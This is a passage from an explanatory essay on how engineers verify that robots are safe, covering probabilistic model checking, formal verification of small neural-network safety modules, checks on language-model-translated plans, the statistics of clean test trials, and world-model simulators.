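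Dennis and colleagues exported their grid model to PRISM, which calculated that the first person never falls into the hole and that the second falls in with probability 0.71875. They attribute the high figure to the robot's habit of moving to the far corner first, before it can tell that anyone is in danger. The engine evaluates only the next action, so its priorities don't count against a move that will leave the robot on the wrong side of the hole. A robot can therefore meet the requirement about people it can reach and still let one of the two fall in most of the time.

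Engineers have since used PRISM on more realistic tasks. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models an inspection robot that visits four waypoints in an area with radiation. If its battery falls below a threshold, it abandons the mission. If the radiation becomes critical, it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. The researchers checked the logic and timing exhaustively with a different tool and used PRISM for what that tool leaves out, including how often radiation events occur and how likely the robot is to enter a forbidden zone. They supplied estimates of these rates and probabilities as inputs, so the results depend on how accurate those estimates are.

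The same tools can also help design a policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) reviews work in which engineers specify what a robot should achieve, and software generates a policy with a guarantee about how likely it is to succeed. These methods use Markov decision processes, in which the robot chooses an action and chance determines the result, so they are closely related to planners that maximise expected utility. The guarantee applies to the model, as in ordinary model checking.

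### What a proof leaves open

Each yes-or-no fact that engineers add to a model can double the number of states. Ten facts give 1,024 states, and thirty give more than a billion. The check of the consequence engine covered 65,536 combinations for four actions. The e-puck considered about thirty actions, which would give more than $10^{36}$ combinations. A mathematical argument could cover any number of actions because the engine treats them all alike, but engineers have to find such a shortcut for each program.

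They can also check the parts of a system separately and then combine the results, or use statistical model checking, in which software examines a sample of runs. *AS2FM* (2025) recommends it for complete robot systems because exhaustive checking takes so much computing power. Statistical model checking can find unusual faults faster than ordinary software testing, but the sample can miss a run in which the robot does harm.

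**The simplified world.** The grid and the e-puck trials were supposed to represent the same situation, but the results were very different.

| | E-puck trials | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| How the robot moves | Drives, which takes time | Reaches any square in one step |
| How the people move | Steadily towards the hole | 50% chance of moving at each step |
| At least one person saved | About 58% of runs | Always |
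| Both people saved | 9% of runs | About 28% of runs |

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how crude the grid is. An e-puck often reached neither "human" in time, which is much less of a problem for a robot that can cross the whole grid in one step. Anyone who relied on the grid's figures would be far too optimistic about the real robot.

Crude models are still good at exposing faults. Luckcuck cites a study of 33 bugs that had occurred while a robot was working in the field. The researchers could reproduce all but one in a simulation with little physical detail. A counterexample from a simple model can lead an engineer to a real mistake in the program, but the absence of one is weaker evidence about how the program will behave in a real house, because the model leaves so much out.

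**False beliefs.** In the grid, the robot received exact information about who was in danger and whether there was a safe path. A care robot has to work this out from its sensors, and Luckcuck notes that checks of this kind assume the sensors are correct. A requirement about beliefs also becomes easier to meet the less the robot detects. If a robot's software cannot record that a woman has taken her tablets, the robot will never give her a second dose while believing she has had the first, so it passes the check even if it gives her two doses.

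A proof about what an agent believes does not show that the belief is true, even when the belief is about the agent's own actions. Fisher and colleagues wrote an agent to fly an unmanned aircraft and checked it against three of the British Rules of the Air, one of which requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. They proved that whenever the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it believes that its own direction is to the right. The proof would still hold if a faulty instrument reported a turn that the aircraft had not made. They accept that engineers also have to analyse how accurate the agent's beliefs are, which their article does not attempt.

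Dennis and colleagues proved that the engine follows the ethical priorities they intended. They explicitly assume that somebody else has already chosen suitable priorities. The proof would also work for a bad ranking. If someone reversed the order to put the robot's safety first, a checker could prove that the engine always protects the robot at people's expense.

Even people who agree with the ranking may not have noticed everything it implies. When an action affects several people, the engine adds up their scores. With the original scores, three people bumped gently count as 12 and one person falling into the hole counts as 10, so the engine would choose to let one person fall in. Checking the engine by itself did not cover this case, because no action in that check could cause more than one collision with a person. Someone has to think of the case and then decide whether three gentle bumps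 are worse than a fall.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating the formulas that engineers have proved into ordinary language, so that people with no training in logic can judge whether the verified requirements are the ones they wanted. A nurse who read that the robot "will never give a dose that it believes the patient has already had" might ask how the robot knows which doses the patient has had.

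### What engineers use now

Model checking is the most common of these methods in research on robots, according to Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*. They narrowed 20,764 search results from 2007 to 2024 down to 181 relevant papers, of which 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving. Ninety papers used temporal logic to express requirements, and another 21 used probabilistic versions of it. About 17% of the papers combined several formal methods, compared with 13% in an earlier survey.

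Azaiez and colleagues warn that their search terms named model checking and theorem proving, which may have inflated the counts for both. The figures also describe published research, so they do not show how many robots on sale have been checked this way.

Some verification tools now fit the way engineers already build robots. Many robots use behaviour trees, diagrams that determine what the robot does next and what it does if that fails. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) present a tool that checks a behaviour tree against requirements in temporal logic and can also generate a working program from the same tree. This leaves less room for mistakes in turning a checked design into code. They have used it with several autonomous robots.

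Researchers have also begun to check plans written by language models. They translate the plan into a set of states and transitions, then search it like any other model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a study with 12 users in which model checking improved the quality of their plans. But none of the research it surveys shows the method working on realistic long tasks, where a plan might contain hundreds of actions. The translation can also be wrong, and then the checker may approve a different plan from the one the robot will follow.

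Most of the case studies that Farrell and colleagues review involve a single robot with a narrow job. Researchers model-checked the rules that control Care-O-bot and provided verification support for behaviours that people in the house add. For a robot that inspects nuclear sites, engineers combined checks of the program with simulation and monitoring during operation. Farrell and colleagues find the clearest successes in places such as closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit what the robot will encounter.

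Practitioners still find it hard to model open environments realistically enough to be useful and simply enough to check. They also struggle to express social, legal and ethical requirements in their modelling languages. When they apply different methods to different parts of a robot, they can't always be sure that the methods verify the same property, or how much to trust the combined results. Farrell and colleagues expect languages for specifying what each component assumes and guarantees, including its uncertainties, to take another 10 to 20 years. They expect certified systems that combine explicit reasoning with learning to take more than 20 years.

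Learned components are already common in robots, but there is much less formal work on them. Azaiez and colleagues surveyed 181 papers, and only 31 applied formal methods to a component based on machine learning or a similar technique. The number of such papers per year peaked at six in 2024.

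## What can be verified when the decisions are learned?

A trained network gives an inspector no rules to read, and it gives a model checker no short list of states to search. But once training stops, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can ask a precise question about all its inputs together: is there any permitted input for which the output is forbidden? Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write this as

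$$\exists x:\; P(x) \land Q(N(x)).$$

Here $N$ is the network, $P$ describes the inputs of interest, such as "an obstacle is close", and $Q$ describes the forbidden outputs, such as "drive forward". If no input $x$ satisfies the formula, the network meets the requirement for every input that satisfies $P$. Any input that does satisfy the formula is a counterexample, which an engineer can feed to the network to see the mistake.

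### Checking a very small network

Suppose, to invent a case, that a network decides whether a robot drives forward or stops. It has two inputs. One is the distance $d$ in metres to the nearest obstacle ahead. The other is a number $z$ between −1 and 1 for how strongly the task calls for moving on. The network computes

$$F = \max(0,\, z+d) - \max(0,\, z-d) - 0.5,$$

and the robot drives forward if $F$ is above 0. Each $\max$ is one unit of the network, which is "off" when it outputs 0. The requirement is that the robot never drives forward when an obstacle is within 0.2 m, whatever the value of $z$.

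Testing thousands of pairs of $d$ and $z$ would still leave infinitely many untested, so an engineer can calculate bounds instead. When $d$ is at most 0.2, the first unit outputs at most 1.2 and the second at least 0, so $F$ is at most 1.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.7. This doesn't settle the matter, because 0.7 is above 0. The bound is too pessimistic because the first unit reaches 1.2 only when $z$ is 1, and the second unit then outputs 0.8 rather than 0.

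She can get a better answer by splitting the problem according to which units are on.

| Units that are on | Formula for $F$ | Largest value when $d \le 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $2d - 0.5$ | −0.1 |
| First only (so $z \le d$) | $z + d - 0.5$ | −0.1 |
| Neither | $-0.5$ | −0.5 |
| Second only | Cannot happen | – |

$F$ is never above 0, so she has proved the requirement for every possible input. If training had produced 0.3 instead of 0.5, the largest value of $F$ would be 0.1, and the input $d = 0.2$, $z = 0.5$ would be a counterexample.

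With two units there are four cases. With 64 units there can be $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion. Corsi and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete in general, which means that a counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network once, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The problem is this hard because a network can encode any logic puzzle, with one input for each true-or-false choice and a forbidden output only when the choices solve the puzzle, so a fast method for all networks would also be a fast method for all such puzzles. In practice, many networks are easier than the worst case because good bounds eliminate most of the cases before the tool examines them.

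### The gap in size

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest in which verification tools are tested on networks of very different sizes. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so a tool that guesses will soon lose. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with splitting, as in the example above.

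| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Vision transformers are the closest of these to a vision-language-action model, but a vision-language-action model with three billion parameters is about 40,000 times as large as the vision transformers in this benchmark. The benchmark's creators kept their networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, finds that many tools still handle only shallow or moderately deep networks with simple units. It predicts that researchers will accept weaker guarantees in order to verify larger networks.

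The requirements for the 138-million-parameter classifier concern small changes to particular photographs, so its size does not by itself show that the gap is closing. The tool has to show, for instance, that slightly altering certain pixels does not change the label. A care robot's camera never records exactly the same image twice, and a proof of this kind does not cover a photograph taken in another room.

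### A large controller and a small safety module

Corsi and colleagues avoid verifying the large network at all. Their design, FEARL, divides the policy into two parts and verifies only the small one. It works as follows:

1. A large controller receives the camera image and the instruction. In one version, this is a vision-language-action model with about 256 million parameters.
2. The controller condenses what it has worked out into a short list of numbers, the summary $z$. A mathematical function at its output forces every number to lie between −1 and 1.
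3. A small safety module receives the summary along with readings $s$ from simple sensors, such as distances to obstacles or the robot's position. It has two layers of 32 units.
4. The safety module chooses the action.

In the version with the vision-language-action model, the safety module has 27 inputs and, by a simple count of its connections, about 2,000 parameters. That is well within the range of current tools. The requirement takes the form

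$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no unsafe action, for every possible } z,$$

where $R$ is a set of sensor readings, such as those with an obstacle directly ahead. The phrase "for every possible $z$" is what protects the robot from its own controller. The controller may misread the instruction or see a doorway where there is a wall, but whatever it gets wrong, its summary still consists of numbers between −1 and 1, and the check has covered all of them. The invented network above has the same structure, with $d$ as the sensor reading and $z$ as the summary.

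This test is demanding because the module must also behave safely for summaries that the controller would never produce. Training doesn't make the module safe for every input, so before the robot is deployed, a verification tool divides the possible inputs into a certified region, where it finds that the module obeys the rules, and an uncertified region, where it can't establish this. During operation, the robot takes the module's actions without further checks in the certified region. In the uncertified region, a safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break a rule.

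"Certified" means less here than "proved" does in model checking. The tool works from samples of 3,500 points and aims for 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified region breaks a rule. The filter does not check actions in that region, so it would miss any violations there.

### What the three bounds guarantee

Corsi and colleagues prove three bounds on how the combined system behaves. Let $V$ be the certified fraction of the inputs and $D$ a measure of how unevenly the robot's experience is spread. If all inputs come up equally often, $D$ is 1. If some come up ten times as often as that, $D$ is 10. Then

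$$\text{rule violations} \le 0.005 \cdot D \cdot V, \qquad \text{steps in the uncertified region} \le D\,(1-V),$$

$$\text{reward lost to the filter} \le T \cdot D\,(1-V) \cdot R_{\max},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in a run and $R_{\max}$ is the most reward a run can earn. The first two bounds are fractions of the robot's steps.

For an indoor task with a certified fraction of 78.9% and runs of up to 500 steps, setting $D$ to 1 gives at most 0.4% violations and at most 21% of steps in the uncertified region. The third bound allows a loss of about 105 times the maximum reward, which is too loose to be useful. $D$ will be much larger than 1 in any real building, because the safety module's inputs include eleven distances, most combinations of which never occur in a room. Once $D$ reaches 5, the second bound exceeds 100%. The formulas show that a larger certified region reduces how much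 the filter can interfere, but the evidence that it interferes little comes from the experiments.

### How FEARL performed

The researchers tested FEARL in simulation on a two-dimensional playground, an indoor task with a wheeled robot and an outdoor task with a four-legged one. They tried two controllers indoors, one they built for the task and one based on a vision-language-action model.

| Task | Certified | Success without filter | Success with filter | Violations without filter | Actions replaced |
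|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

With the filter on, no robot broke a rule in any of these tasks. Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, and engineers have to do it only once for each trained module.

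Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, which is fair for three of the rows. But the vision-language-action version lost almost 12 percentage points of success, although it broke rules in under 3% of runs without the filter. The filter must therefore have caused many runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. This version also had a larger certified region than the custom controller, but a large region helps little if the robot spends its time outside it, and the filter replaced this version's actions about nine times as often.

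The percentages in the "certified" column can also mislead, because the paper defines them over all possible inputs, including those where no rule applies and any action is acceptable. In the outdoor task, the rules restrict the robot only when it is near an edge of its area and facing towards or away from that edge, which is a quarter of all positions and headings. If the uncertified 17.3% lies entirely within that quarter, it makes up 69% of the situations in which the robot could break a rule. An inspector should ask for the certified share of those situations, which could be much lower than 82.7%.

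In these tasks, the robot had only three or four actions to choose from, so at every step software could filter out any that broke the rules with almost no computation. Corsi and colleagues give two reasons for a certificate anyway. The first is that a filter alone would not show in advance how much the robot depends on it. That reason applies to these experiments. The second is that filtering takes a lot of computation when a robot can move in continuously many ways. Their method allows continuous movements, but they have not yet tested it on them.

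### From simulation to a physical robot

The team then ran a version of the indoor policy, without retraining, on a real wheeled robot in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. With the filter on, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs and never collided. With the filter off, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. In one run, a tracking device gave the controller the wrong position. The robot lost its way but still avoided the obstacles, as it was designed to do when the controller is wrong.

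Eighteen runs is a small test. A robot that collided in 15% of runs would still complete 18 without a collision about one time in twenty. The certificate is meant to provide the confidence that such a short test can't, but it applies to the numbers that reach the safety module, which can differ from what is in the room.

The robot's laser scanner measures distance by detecting reflected light. If the scanner gets no valid reading in some direction, the software records the maximum distance, 3 metres, so a glass door that returns no reflection would look like open space, and driving towards it would satisfy every rule. The software also averages the latest three to five scans, taken about a tenth of a second apart, to smooth out noise. An average of five scans is about 0.2 seconds out of date. If a person walks towards the robot at one metre per second, the reading is 0.2 m too long, so by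 the time it falls to the 0.2 m threshold, the person has reached the scanner. Corsi and colleagues state that the guarantee holds as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated, but a perfectly calibrated scanner would still have both problems.

The specification itself can have faults, which validation is meant to find. The indoor robot uses eleven distance readings, spread across the half-circle in front of it. As written in the paper, the rule for an obstacle straight ahead applies when all three central readings are below 0.2 m. At that distance, neighbouring readings are about 6 cm apart, so a table leg 4 cm wide would shorten only one of them and no rule would apply. If obstacles are close by on both the left and the right, the rules forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward, which are the robot's only actions.

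The certificate also covers one decision at a time. This is reasonable for a slow robot that moves at most about 6 cm per step, since it can stop well within 20 cm. For a faster robot, engineers would have to verify the network together with the machine's physics. Kaulen and colleagues mention a tool, CORA, that can do this, for example to check that a car keeps a safe distance over time.

### "Do not hit the wall" and "do not hand the child the medicine"

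A requirement is physically defined if engineers can state it in quantities the robot measures, such as distance, speed or force. An example is "Do not hit the wall." A requirement is semantically defined if it depends on what things are or what they mean to people. "Do not hand the child the medicine" depends on which object is medicine and which person is a child, and distance readings don't show either. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a robot that should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table.

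To verify the rule about the child, an engineer would have to define $P$, the set of inputs in which a child is present. For a camera, $P$ contains every image that shows a child, from any angle and in any light, and nobody can write down a definition of that set.

The controller might supply the missing fact. Suppose one number in its summary, $z_{\text{child}}$, is above 0 whenever it detects a child. Engineers could then check the safety module against

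$$z_{\text{child}} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{do not hand over the medicine, for every sensor reading.}$$

The check might succeed, but it no longer protects against a mistaken controller. The rule about the wall holds for every summary, right or wrong, but the rule about the child applies only when the summary is right. It therefore gives no protection when the controller mistakes a tall ten-year-old for an adult. The proofs about what a rational agent believes have the same weakness.

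Researchers can check some statements about images by using a second network to generate the images. In one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, this network generates pictures of a car on the road from five numbers, one for the car's distance and four for the surroundings. The verifier varies these numbers within small ranges and checks that the distance estimated from the picture matches the distance used to generate it, so it has five inputs to consider instead of thousands of pixels. But the result covers only pictures that the generator can produce. A similar check for children would need a generator that can produce pictures of every child who might ever be in the house.

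Designers can sometimes replace a semantic rule with a stricter physical one. For example, a robot that may never carry anything out of the kitchen can't hand medicine to a child in the living room, and its position is easy to measure. But it also can't bring medicine to an adult there. Such substitutes work best when the task rarely requires what they forbid.

### Checking what the robot thinks you asked for

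A semantic rule can also be written in logic if a learned model supplies the meaning of the words. For example,

$$\neg\,\text{give}(\text{medicine}, \text{child}) \;\;\mathcal{U}\;\; \text{give}(\text{medicine}, \text{grandmother})$$

uses the "until" operator $\mathcal{U}$ to require that the robot gives the medicine to the grandmother, and does not give it to the child before then. A planner can guarantee that its plan satisfies this formula. Whether the plan is safe then depends on whether the formula expresses what the person wanted, and whether the robot has matched "child" and "medicine" to the right things in the room.

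Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation, presents a system that lets people examine both. Quartey and three colleagues developed the system, called LIMP, which handles an instruction in four steps:

1. A language model translates the instruction into temporal logic, using three skills: going near something, picking it up and releasing it. "The whiteboard in front of the toy" becomes an expression that records the relation between the two objects.
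2. LIMP lists the objects and the sequence of subgoals in English and asks whether they match what the user meant. If they don't, she explains the mistake and the language model tries again.
3. Vision models look for every candidate object in images that the robot took earlier, place them on a three-dimensional map and discard those in the wrong position. If there are three whiteboards, only the one in front of the toy should remain.
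4. A planner works through the formula. At each stage, it marks the places the robot has to reach and those it has to avoid, then searches for a path.

The person's check matters because a formula can look right and permit too much. Quartey points out that the formula for "eventually the kitchen, and then eventually the fridge" does not forbid an earlier visit to the fridge. A care robot told to serve breakfast and then give the tablets could have the formula

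$$\Diamond(\text{breakfast} \land \Diamond\,\text{tablets}).$$

A robot that gives the tablets, serves breakfast and gives the tablets again satisfies this formula, but the patient gets a double dose. The formula needs another clause to forbid this. Someone who reads "breakfast, then tablets" in the English version may well approve the formula without noticing that the clause is missing.

The researchers tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments, against two other systems built on the same language model. One chose a sequence of skills directly, and the other wrote program code. A plan counted as successful if it met every requirement in the instruction.

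| Kind of instruction | Number | LIMP | Skill sequence | Program code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions of objects | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex or indirect language | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Simple, structured phrasing | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex ordering | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Ordering and spatial descriptions | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |

LIMP's plans were right for about 118 of the 150 instructions, compared with about 95 for the skill-sequence system and 82 for the code-writing one. Its advantage came from the last two rows, which include instructions such as never returning to the lift after seeing the front desk. Quartey attributes this to the planner, which treats forbidden places as obstacles when it searches for a path.

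Every plan came from a formal specification, but about one instruction in five still led to a wrong plan. That rate is for LIMP's initial translations, before anyone corrected them. Quartey reports that success improved after a few rounds of correction. The language model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model might translate considerably better.

LIMP did worse than the skill-sequence system when the instruction left something unsaid. In one case, the speaker mentioned liking fruit and asked the robot to put something they would like on the yellow sofa. The translation into logic works best when the speaker names the objects, and here the robot had to suggest some. Many requests to a care robot are indirect in this way, so those that matter most to people may not be the easiest to verify.

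LIMP also does not check whether a request is good. If a visitor tells the robot to give the child the medicine, LIMP could translate the instruction perfectly and produce a plan that satisfies it.

### From the request to the room

After the user approves the right interpretation, the robot still has to find the right things, carry out its plan and keep track of what has changed. Quartey divides these concerns into intent, action and world, and each step leaves something unverified that requires other evidence.

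**Intent.** Object detector errors were the main source of mistakes when LIMP matched words to objects. Users can inspect the result on a three-dimensional map, but the system doesn't let them correct a misidentified object. LIMP also interprets spatial words such as "left of" from the starting point of its map, not from the speaker's position. If a woman facing the other way asks for the bottle to the left of the kettle, the robot selects the one to the right of the kettle from her view, and she approves it because the summary still reads "bottle left of kettle".

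**Action.** LIMP assumes that the robot already has working skills and that the room doesn't change. A second system in the dissertation, PACTS, trains skills that predict their own effects. Each time the network proposes a series of movements, it also estimates which conditions will become true, such as "the door is open" or "the robot is holding the cup". A planner uses these estimates to decide what the robot should do next. In one simulated run, somebody closed a door while the robot was pushing a block towards it. The estimates changed, and the planner had the robot open the door again before continuing.

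In that two-dimensional task, the estimates matched the simulator's own record about 92% to 94% of the time, depending on the type of network. In two simulated kitchen tasks, they matched 82% to 91% of the time, and a separate network trained to judge the conditions was more accurate for two of the four types. The estimates are predictions by the same network that controls the arm. Before the gripper closes, the network predicts that the robot will be holding the cup, and only a new observation can show whether the cup slipped. A person has to choose the list of conditions, so the network cannot report that the tablet fell on the floor if the list has no condition for it.

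Each task changes the scene in which the next one takes place. A third system, REALM, keeps a detailed three-dimensional model of the scene and updates it according to what each plan should have achieved. In the test, the first instruction had the robot move a ball from under a garden table to a spot beside a tree, and the second referred to the same ball. The robot planned its second task with the ball beside the tree, whereas with the original map it would have looked under the table. The movements were simulated and the images taken afterwards were synthetic, so the test shows only that the model stays consistent with the plan. If a real robot had dropped the ball halfway, the model would have placed it beside the tree until camera images corrected it.

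Quartey warns against multiplying the probabilities that each of these steps is right (95% for each of the three would give about 86% overall), because one mistake can affect every step. Suppose the robot mistakes a bottle of cleaning fluid for the cough medicine. The summary for the user lists "cough medicine", the skill estimates that the robot is holding the cough medicine, and the updated scene has the cough medicine on the tray. All three are consistent even though the bottle contains cleaning fluid.

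## How much testing would show that a robot is safe enough?

A person who watches the robot deliver the supposed cough medicine and reads the label will notice that the bottle contains cleaning fluid, even if the robot's records are all consistent. Testing can find such mistakes because it examines what the robot actually does. But each trial covers only one occasion, so an inspector has to decide how many trials without a harmful decision she needs to see before she believes such decisions are rare.

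### Counting clean trials

Suppose a robot makes a harmful decision with probability $p$ in each task. The chance that it completes $n$ tasks without one is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a given $p$ at 95% confidence, the inspector needs a clean record so long that a robot this bad would achieve it only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works well when $p$ is small. If a robot succeeds in all 20 trials, the inspector can also solve the formula for $1-p$, which gives $0.05^{1/20}$, or about 0.86. The result therefore supports only the claim that the robot succeeds more than about 86% of the time. A robot that fails one task in seven would still have nearly a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 trials.

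| Rate of harmful decisions to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Time for 100 robots doing 20 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 4 years |

Even a limit of one harmful decision in 100,000 tasks allows one every five days if 1,000 homes each have a robot that does 20 tasks a day.

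The test can also fail robots that are safe enough. A robot three times safer than the limit, with one harmful decision in 300,000 tasks, has only a 37% chance of completing 300,000 tasks without one. To have a 95% chance of passing, a robot would need a rate of about one harmful decision in 5.8 million tasks. The inspector can allow one harmful decision, but she then needs about 474,000 tasks, or 237 days, to support the same claim. She should choose the rule before the test begins, because extending a test whenever it goes badly gives a dangerous robot extra chances to pass.

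### When the trials are not like real use

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the robot's later work. Both assumptions often fail in homes.

Suppose the 100 robots work in 100 different homes, and some homes have a feature that makes the robot dangerous, such as a glass door that its scanner does not detect. If a robot in such a home soon makes a harmful decision, the 3,000 tasks in each home provide little more information than a single observation of that home. A clean record then rules out only the possibility that more than about 3% of homes have the feature. That is a much weaker claim than saying the robots make at most one harmful decision in 100,000 tasks, even though they completed 300,000.

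Trial results also depend on the mix of situations tested. If the robot makes harmful decisions only when children are present, and they are present in 1% of the trials but 10% of real tasks, harmful decisions will be ten times as frequent in use as in the trials. Software updates also weaken the evidence, because the earlier trials tested a different version of the robot.

Engineers can reduce the number of trials by staging dangerous situations. Suppose a child asks for medicine in one task out of 1,000. If the robot handles 299 staged requests correctly, the inspector can claim that it gets fewer than one in 100 wrong, which would mean fewer than one harmful decision of this kind in 100,000 tasks. Without staging, she would need 300,000 trials to make the same claim. The claim depends on a good estimate of how often children ask and on staged requests that resemble real ones, and it doesn't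 cover dangers she didn't think to stage.

### Driverless cars and school buses

Driverless cars have the best records of any robots that work among the public. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same formula to deaths on American roads. There were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that people drove, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

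A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover this distance, and would have to do so without a single death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before people began to use such cars, that they were safe.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven about 57 million miles without a human driver by January 2025. At the national rate for human drivers, that distance would involve about 0.6 deaths, too few for a useful comparison. Serious injuries are more common, and the company's own researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same places. This is strong evidence about injuries, but much of it came from cars that were already carrying passengers, so nobody could have used it to decide whether the cars should start carrying them.

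A low crash rate does not show that a car follows the rules people expect it to follow. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The company said nobody had been injured. An illegal pass causes a crash only if a child is crossing at that moment. If one illegal pass in 10,000 caused a crash, 20 passes would add only 0.002 to the expected number of crashes, which is too little to notice in the injury figures.

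To test whether a car obeys the rule to wait for stopped school buses, an inspector has to count how many it met and how often it waited. Miles driven are a poor measure, because a car could drive millions of them at night or in the school holidays and never meet a school bus. Similarly, a care robot could enter bedrooms without knocking every day for years, and the accident log might not show it.

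### Trials inside a simulator

Trials on real robots take a lot of work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 runs of a robot policy took 100 hours of human labour. At that pace, 300,000 runs would take one person working full time about six years. A simulator can run many trials at once, without the risk that a robot's mistake will hurt someone.

In a conventional simulator, engineers build a model of every object and program the physics. This is slow, and it works badly for things like cloth and liquids. Researchers have therefore begun to use world models, which are neural networks that learn from video to predict what a robot's cameras will record next. An evaluation goes like this:

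1. The world model receives the camera images from the start of a task.
2. The policy chooses a movement based on those images.
3. The world model generates the images that it predicts the movement would produce.
4. The policy chooses its next movement from the generated images, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.
5. A person or another model watches the resulting video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

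In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built such a system by further training Veo 2, a video-generation model, on robot data. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials of a real two-armed robot. In the main comparison, eight versions of a vision-language-action model attempted 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The world model ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved.

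A world model whose predictions correlate with real success rates is more useful to a developer than to an inspector. Suppose three policies succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of real trials, and the world model predicts 20%, 30% and 40%. The ranking is perfect, and Pearson correlation, the usual measure of agreement, has its maximum value of 1 because the predictions plotted against the real rates lie on a rising straight line. A developer who wants the best policy can rely on these predictions, but an inspector needs to know the actual success rate, and each prediction is only half of it.

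The researchers also edited the starting images to create unfamiliar scenes, then recreated those scenes in the laboratory. For their best policy, the world model correctly predicted that a new object to handle would lower the success rate more than a new background would, and that toys nearby would lower it least. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, which was more familiar.

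The researchers looked for dangerous behaviour in the same way. They generated scenes with hazards and ambiguous requests, used a language model to filter out unsuitable ones, and ran the policy in the rest. In one scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was close to the block, and its gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that still had scissors on it. The researchers recreated both scenes with real props and observed the same behaviour. Finding failures like these is the most convincing use of a world model, because people can check them with a few careful real trials.

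### How well the simulated verdicts match

World models do not all err in the same direction. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found, like the Veo study, that world models tended to underestimate how well policies perform. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that tasks were easier in its world models than on the real robot, though it had only five real runs for each task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared world models with a conventional simulator rather than a real robot, and some of them showed the robot completing its task after it had failed to grasp the object in the simulator. An inspector therefore can't correct every world model by adding a fixed amount.

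Some world models cannot rank policies reliably. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies in five world models, and some of the models put two of the policies in the wrong order.

The best recent agreement is very high. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 matched sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates, with GPT-5 judging the generated videos. But agreement about success rates can hide disagreement about individual runs. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) replayed the recorded actions from 105 real runs in a world model, and people judged the resulting videos. Its published percentages imply these counts:

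| | Real robot succeeded | Real robot failed |
|---|---|---|
| World model showed success | 3 | 7 |
| World model showed failure | 6 | 89 |

The real robot succeeded nine times (8.6%) and the world model showed ten successes (9.5%), but only three runs were successes in both. The overall rates are close because the world model's seven false successes nearly cancelled out the six real ones it missed. These errors barely affect a comparison of average performance, but they could hide the one run in which the robot hurts a person.

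Ma and colleagues compared seven world models and found that whether the video kept following the robot's actions over a long run mattered more for evaluation than how realistic it looked. The model with the most realistic frames was not the best evaluator. Small errors build up because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. The Veo study used runs of only eight seconds, far shorter than a task like serving breakfast, and in some of its videos an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

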